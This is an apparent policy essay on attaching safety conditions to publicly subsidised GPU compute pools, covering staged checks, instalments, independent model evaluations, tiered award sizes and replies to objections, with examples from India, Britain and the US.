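| Stage | Who does it | Likely cost | Evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and purpose check | Pool operator | Up to a day of staff time | Who owns the applicant and what it wants to train | Refuse the application |
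| Safety plan | Developer writes it; independent reviewer approves it | Hours to several weeks | Expected dangers, planned tests and results that would stop a release | Delay the award until the plan is adequate |
| Instalments | Pool operator | Little, since billing records already exist | Hours used, number of linked GPUs and type of job | Withhold the next instalment |
| Incident reports | Developer | A few hours per incident | What went wrong and who might suffer | Pause the project; end the award if the developer hid something |
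| Evaluation before publication | Independent evaluator | Hours for automated tests; months for a large model | Results from the model itself | Keep back hours or a deposit |
| Later reports | Developer | About a day per report | New versions, known users and problems found after release | Reject new applications while a report is overdue |

India's registration checks, which the Takshashila Institution describes, show whether an applicant is eligible but give little information about what the applicant will make. An operator should also ask what data the applicant will use and who will receive the model. A malicious applicant can lie, but a false answer would give the operator clear grounds to end the award.

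The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit organisation, already restricts the use of a GPU cluster for researchers. Under its *New Project Approval Form*, researchers may use the cluster only for safety projects that CAIS has approved in advance. Anyone who runs something else faces temporary or permanent suspension.

In a useful safety plan, the developer specifies which results would stop a release. For example, it might promise to withhold its model's weights if the model gives working instructions for breaking into a bank on more than 1 percent of test prompts. A developer that sets the limit after seeing the results can choose one that its model passes.

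Governments have good reason to require specific safety work from applicants, instead of just giving hours to those that seem to care most about safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who compete to build a dangerous technology and decide how much to spend on safety. Subsidising a developer that was much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually made the outcome safer, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more safety-conscious often made it less safe. A plausible explanation is that the subsidy makes the favoured developer a stronger competitor, so its rivals cut back on safety to keep up. The result comes from theory rather than from any real pool.

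GPU-hours could be released in instalments, subject to safety checks. Britain already controls the release of hours for technical reasons. One possible test in UKRI's trial month for newcomers was whether they had used at least 10,000 GPU-hours, and the *AI open access call* sets usage quotas over the life of each project.

The check must not leave expensive machines idle. If a developer with 1,000 reserved GPUs has to wait a week for approval, 168,000 GPU-hours go to waste. The reviewer should therefore start when the developer has used perhaps 80 percent of an instalment, so that training can continue during the review.

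Reportable incidents could include the theft of a model, an attack by the model on another computer system, or the discovery of an unexpected dangerous ability. The research grant terms that the University of Bristol publishes for Isambard-AI give the university a month to report a formal misconduct investigation, which is much too slow for a stolen model. European data protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a serious data breach, which would be a better deadline. Developers will hide problems if they lose GPU-hours for every report, so the heavy penalty should be for concealment.

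Penalties should match the seriousness of the breach. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the compute providers who can enforce export controls could also supply the monitoring and graduated sanctions that a shared resource needs. A pool's operator could warn a developer about a late report, pause the project after a second late report, and end the award only for serious or repeated breaches.

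When a developer trains a model on a public machine, the finished model is already there. The contract can let an evaluator test a copy without moving it off the machine, which protects the developer's secrets and avoids relying on the developer's own account of the results. The evaluator can then publish a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who downloads the model can use it to check that they have the version the evaluator tested.

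For an open-weight model, the evaluator should also test a version without safeguards, because users can remove them. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers already often give models with reduced safeguards to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so that it can look for national security risks.

The pool's leverage shrinks as the developer uses up its hours. A company that cares only about money will cooperate if

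value of what the pool keeps back > cost of the evaluation + cost of the delay.

Suppose a company is allocated a million GPU-hours, worth $1.45 million at India's monthly bid price for an H100, and the pool withholds 10 percent of the hours, worth $145,000, until the evaluation is done. If the company spends $20,000 of staff time on the evaluation and a month's delay costs it $100,000, it has a financial reason to cooperate. But the withheld hours are worth little to a company that has finished its model, so the main evaluation should take place when the model is nearly complete and still needs its final fine-tuning. A refundable deposit would also work, though poor start-ups would find it hard to pay.

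The terms for Isambard-AI show how a funder could keep monitoring developers after they release a model. The funder can request information for seven years after the grant ends and require a final report within three months. It will not consider another application from a grant holder whose report is overdue. These duties apply to the university that hosts the machine, but a pool could write similar ones for its users. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend linking funding and renewal to periodic reports on outcomes, which would work for developers that hope for another award.

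### Lessons from research funding

Sastry and colleagues warn that subsidised compute needs oversight because badly supervised science grants have sometimes funded research that was unethical or unjustifiably risky. Research funders have dealt with this problem for decades.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) attaches biosafety rules to its grants for work with altered genetic material. An institution needs a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of whom come from outside. Once an institution accepts NIH support for such work, the rules cover all its research of that kind, including privately funded projects. If it breaks the rules, it can lose its funding. A similar rule for AI would require a developer that uses subsidised GPUs to meet safety requirements for all its models of that kind, including those it trains on private GPUs.

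Research ethics boards provide another precedent. Under American federal rules, a board must approve most government-funded experiments on people before they begin. Unlike a reviewer who only scores applications, the board can also suspend a study that causes unexpected harm.

Biosafety committees can draw on broad scientific agreement about which organisms need which precautions, and on a system that sorts laboratories into four levels of containment. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. The biological levels also depend on how dangerous the work is, not how much it costs, so a pool that relied only on GPU-hours would be cruder. But research committees can spend more time on paperwork than on danger, and most of their members work for the institution whose projects they judge.

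In February 2025, Davies and Vipra recommended that governments explore conditions on access to public compute, possibly including safety testing designed with regulators and standards bodies. They also warned that strict rules could deter valuable research.

Governments have adopted parts of such a system. Britain has asked some applicants how they will manage ethical issues, and India pays its foundation-model developers in stages. But the criteria in a 2025 UK government call for time on Isambard-AI covered the project's fit with the priority area, its ambition, and the applicant's experience and need for compute. California's CalCompute has no users yet, so it could start with a full set of conditions.

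The United States already has much of what it would need for a larger scheme. CAISI made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and announced voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. NAIRR could ask CAISI to test the few large general-purpose models that the public programme produces.

### A worked example with three sizes of award

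A pool could match its safety requirements to the size of the award. The table below assumes that a day of staff time costs $500 and a GPU-hour costs $1.45. Staff time includes work by the developer, the pool and the evaluators.

| | 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 million GPU-hours | 18 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the award | $72,500 | $1.45 million | $26 million |
| Before the award | Identity check and one-page declaration | Safety plan with independent approval | The same, plus a named safety lead and a plan to prevent theft |
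| During training | Hours in one instalment; incident reports | Four instalments; incident reports | Eight instalments; incident reports; tests on partly trained models |
| Before publication | Automated tests on the pool's machines | Two-week independent evaluation with human testers | Three-month outside evaluation, with and without safeguards |
| Afterwards | One final report | Yearly reports for two years | Reports every six months for five years |
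| Staff time | 3 days | 80 days | 1,200 days |
| GPU-hours for tests | 100 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Total cost | $1,650 | $47,000 | $745,000 |
| Cost as a share of the award | 2.3 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.9 percent |

If a day of staff time costs $1,500, as it might for experienced evaluators in a rich country, the share rises to between 6 and 9 percent. That cost is significant but still modest compared with the value of the free GPU-hours.

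The smallest award could go to a team adapting an open-weight model for a hospital. The team would declare what it wants to build and promise to report incidents. If it wanted to publish the model, it would submit a copy for standard tests in its users' languages. The pool would run these tests, so the team would not have to hire a safety specialist.

The British government offered awards of between 200,000 and a million GPU hours in its *AIRR compute opportunity AI for Science*, so several universities and companies could fall into the middle tier. Both automated programs and people would test the model, because the standard prompts may miss a scam that only a native speaker would recognise.

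The 18-million-hour award is about the size of Sarvam's. Evaluators would test partly trained models for emerging dangerous abilities while the developer could still change the training data or delay the next instalment's work. The developer would also have to show that the weights would be hard to steal. This matters less if the developer plans to publish them, but it might decide not to after seeing the test results.

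The tiers need clear boundaries, which a pool could set at 100,000 and 5 million GPU-hours, fairly close to the amounts of compute at which EU duties begin. The pool should add up all the awards that a company and its affiliates receive in a year. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the stricter tiers by splitting its request into 20 small applications.

A project's size should only set its starting tier. Fifty thousand GPU-hours could be enough to fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens 200 times, and a single run might remove a model's safeguards. A small project that designs proteins or looks for weaknesses in software could therefore move up a tier, while a very large weather model could move down. Safety researchers sometimes have to train harmful models to study them, and the pool should allow this if they keep the models contained and do not release them.

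### Objections and replies

Frontier laboratories do not need the pool and can buy GPUs elsewhere if a government sets conditions they dislike. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, according to The Economist's *How to make AI safety—and free of America and China*. A condition on public GPU-hours therefore cannot replace laws for the most capable models, which carry some of the greatest risks.

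An access condition can still cover models that those laws miss. A government that pays for a public chatbot has a duty to find out whether it gives dangerous medical advice, even if much stronger models exist. Testing these models would also give evaluators experience in languages that the large laboratories test less.

**Recipients can train or release elsewhere.** A company could pretrain a model on public GPUs and do the final fine-tuning on a private cloud, so that the public uses a different model from the one the pool tested. The contract can partly prevent this by covering every later version that the developer makes from the publicly funded model, wherever the training happens. The fingerprint would show whether a published model matches the tested one.

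Some companies would turn the award down instead. An ordinary user in India receives a 40 percent subsidy, worth $580,000 on a million H100-hours at the bid price. If the pool pays its own staff and the evaluators, the developer's share of the middle-tier work is about 40 days, or $20,000. Most companies would accept that cost. A long delay could cost them much more, so the pool should commit to deadlines for its own reviews.

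A developer could also spread its training over several providers. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that better methods of distributed training could let someone build a dangerous model on many small clusters that nobody monitors. The pool's operator cannot monitor work on machines it does not control. It can require developers to declare such work and end the awards of those who lie, but it will catch only some of them.

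**Compute is a poor guide to risk after fine-tuning.** According to *The Closing Window*, training-compute thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. The second condition is already doubtful. Ansari cites research on four ways to get around a threshold, including fine-tuning an existing model and giving a model more compute when it answers questions. A system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it can try each problem many times. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that better training methods weaken fixed thresholds further, because dangerous abilities may need less compute each year.

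The tiers avoid part of this problem by using GPU-hours to decide how much scrutiny a project gets and test results to judge the model. Evaluators can measure what a model could do in practice by giving it tools and several attempts at each task. The developer should repeat the tests after any major fine-tuning. But when the weights are open, anyone can fine-tune them after the last test. The only real protection is to test before release how easily fine-tuning could make the model dangerous and, if necessary, keep the weights private.

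Safety requirements would burden small firms most, because writing a safety plan takes roughly the same effort whether a company has 10 employees or 1,000. If the developer of a 50,000-hour project had to meet the middle tier's requirements, the $47,000 bill would be 65 percent of the award's value. Large companies with lawyers would comply more easily, so the condition would strengthen the firms that public pools are supposed to challenge.

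This is the main reason to have a very light first tier. The pool's operator can also write the tests once and run them for everyone. India's IT ministry has already published free testing software, which other governments could adapt for their own languages. For small projects, the operator should pay for the evaluation and not deduct it from the developer's GPU-hours.

There are too few evaluators. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70 percent of new PhDs in AI go straight into the private sector. If a government demands more tests than it can staff, it will get long queues or superficial reports.

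The Indian pool gives an idea of how many people such a scheme would need. If all 237 ordinary projects were in the lowest tier and each took the pool's staff one day, they would keep about one person busy for a year. If five of the 20 foundation-model projects were in the top tier, at 700 evaluator-days each, and the other 15 were in the middle tier, at 40 days each, they would need about 4,100 days, or 19 people for a year.

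At $500 a day this would cost $2.1 million, which is almost the whole five-year budget for "Safe & Trusted AI" in the IndiaAI Mission but only 0.4 percent of the mission's computing budget. Finding 19 qualified people is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. A government could begin with the largest awards, share evaluators with other countries and use some of its GPU-hours to train more evaluators. Testing a chatbot in Marathi also needs fluent speakers who understand local fraud, many of whom will not have a PhD in AI.

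**A state with shares in a developer is judging its own investment when it tests that developer's models.** India's IT ministry runs the programme that supports Sarvam and has published safety tests of one of Sarvam's models. A bad result could reduce the value of the state's claim on the company's shares and embarrass the minister who announced the model. Embarrassment is probably the stronger pressure, because the state's expected stake is only 1 or 2 percent.

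Another public body, whose budget does not depend on the ministry, should therefore choose the evaluators and decide whether a model has passed. It should publish its methods and results, except for details that would help an attacker. People from outside the government could sit on its board, as outsiders do on biosafety committees. The body would not be completely independent, because the government could still appoint friendly members, but officials would find it harder to hide a failed test of a model they had promoted.

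The same body should decide whether to withhold the next instalment. Otherwise a ministry could report that a model is dangerous and keep paying for its training. Stopping an 18-million-hour award halfway would deprive the developer of GPU-hours worth about $13 million, which is close to the EU's €15 million fine. For a 50,000-hour award, the pool could withhold at most $72,500 worth of GPU-hours, so exclusion from future awards would often be the more serious threat.
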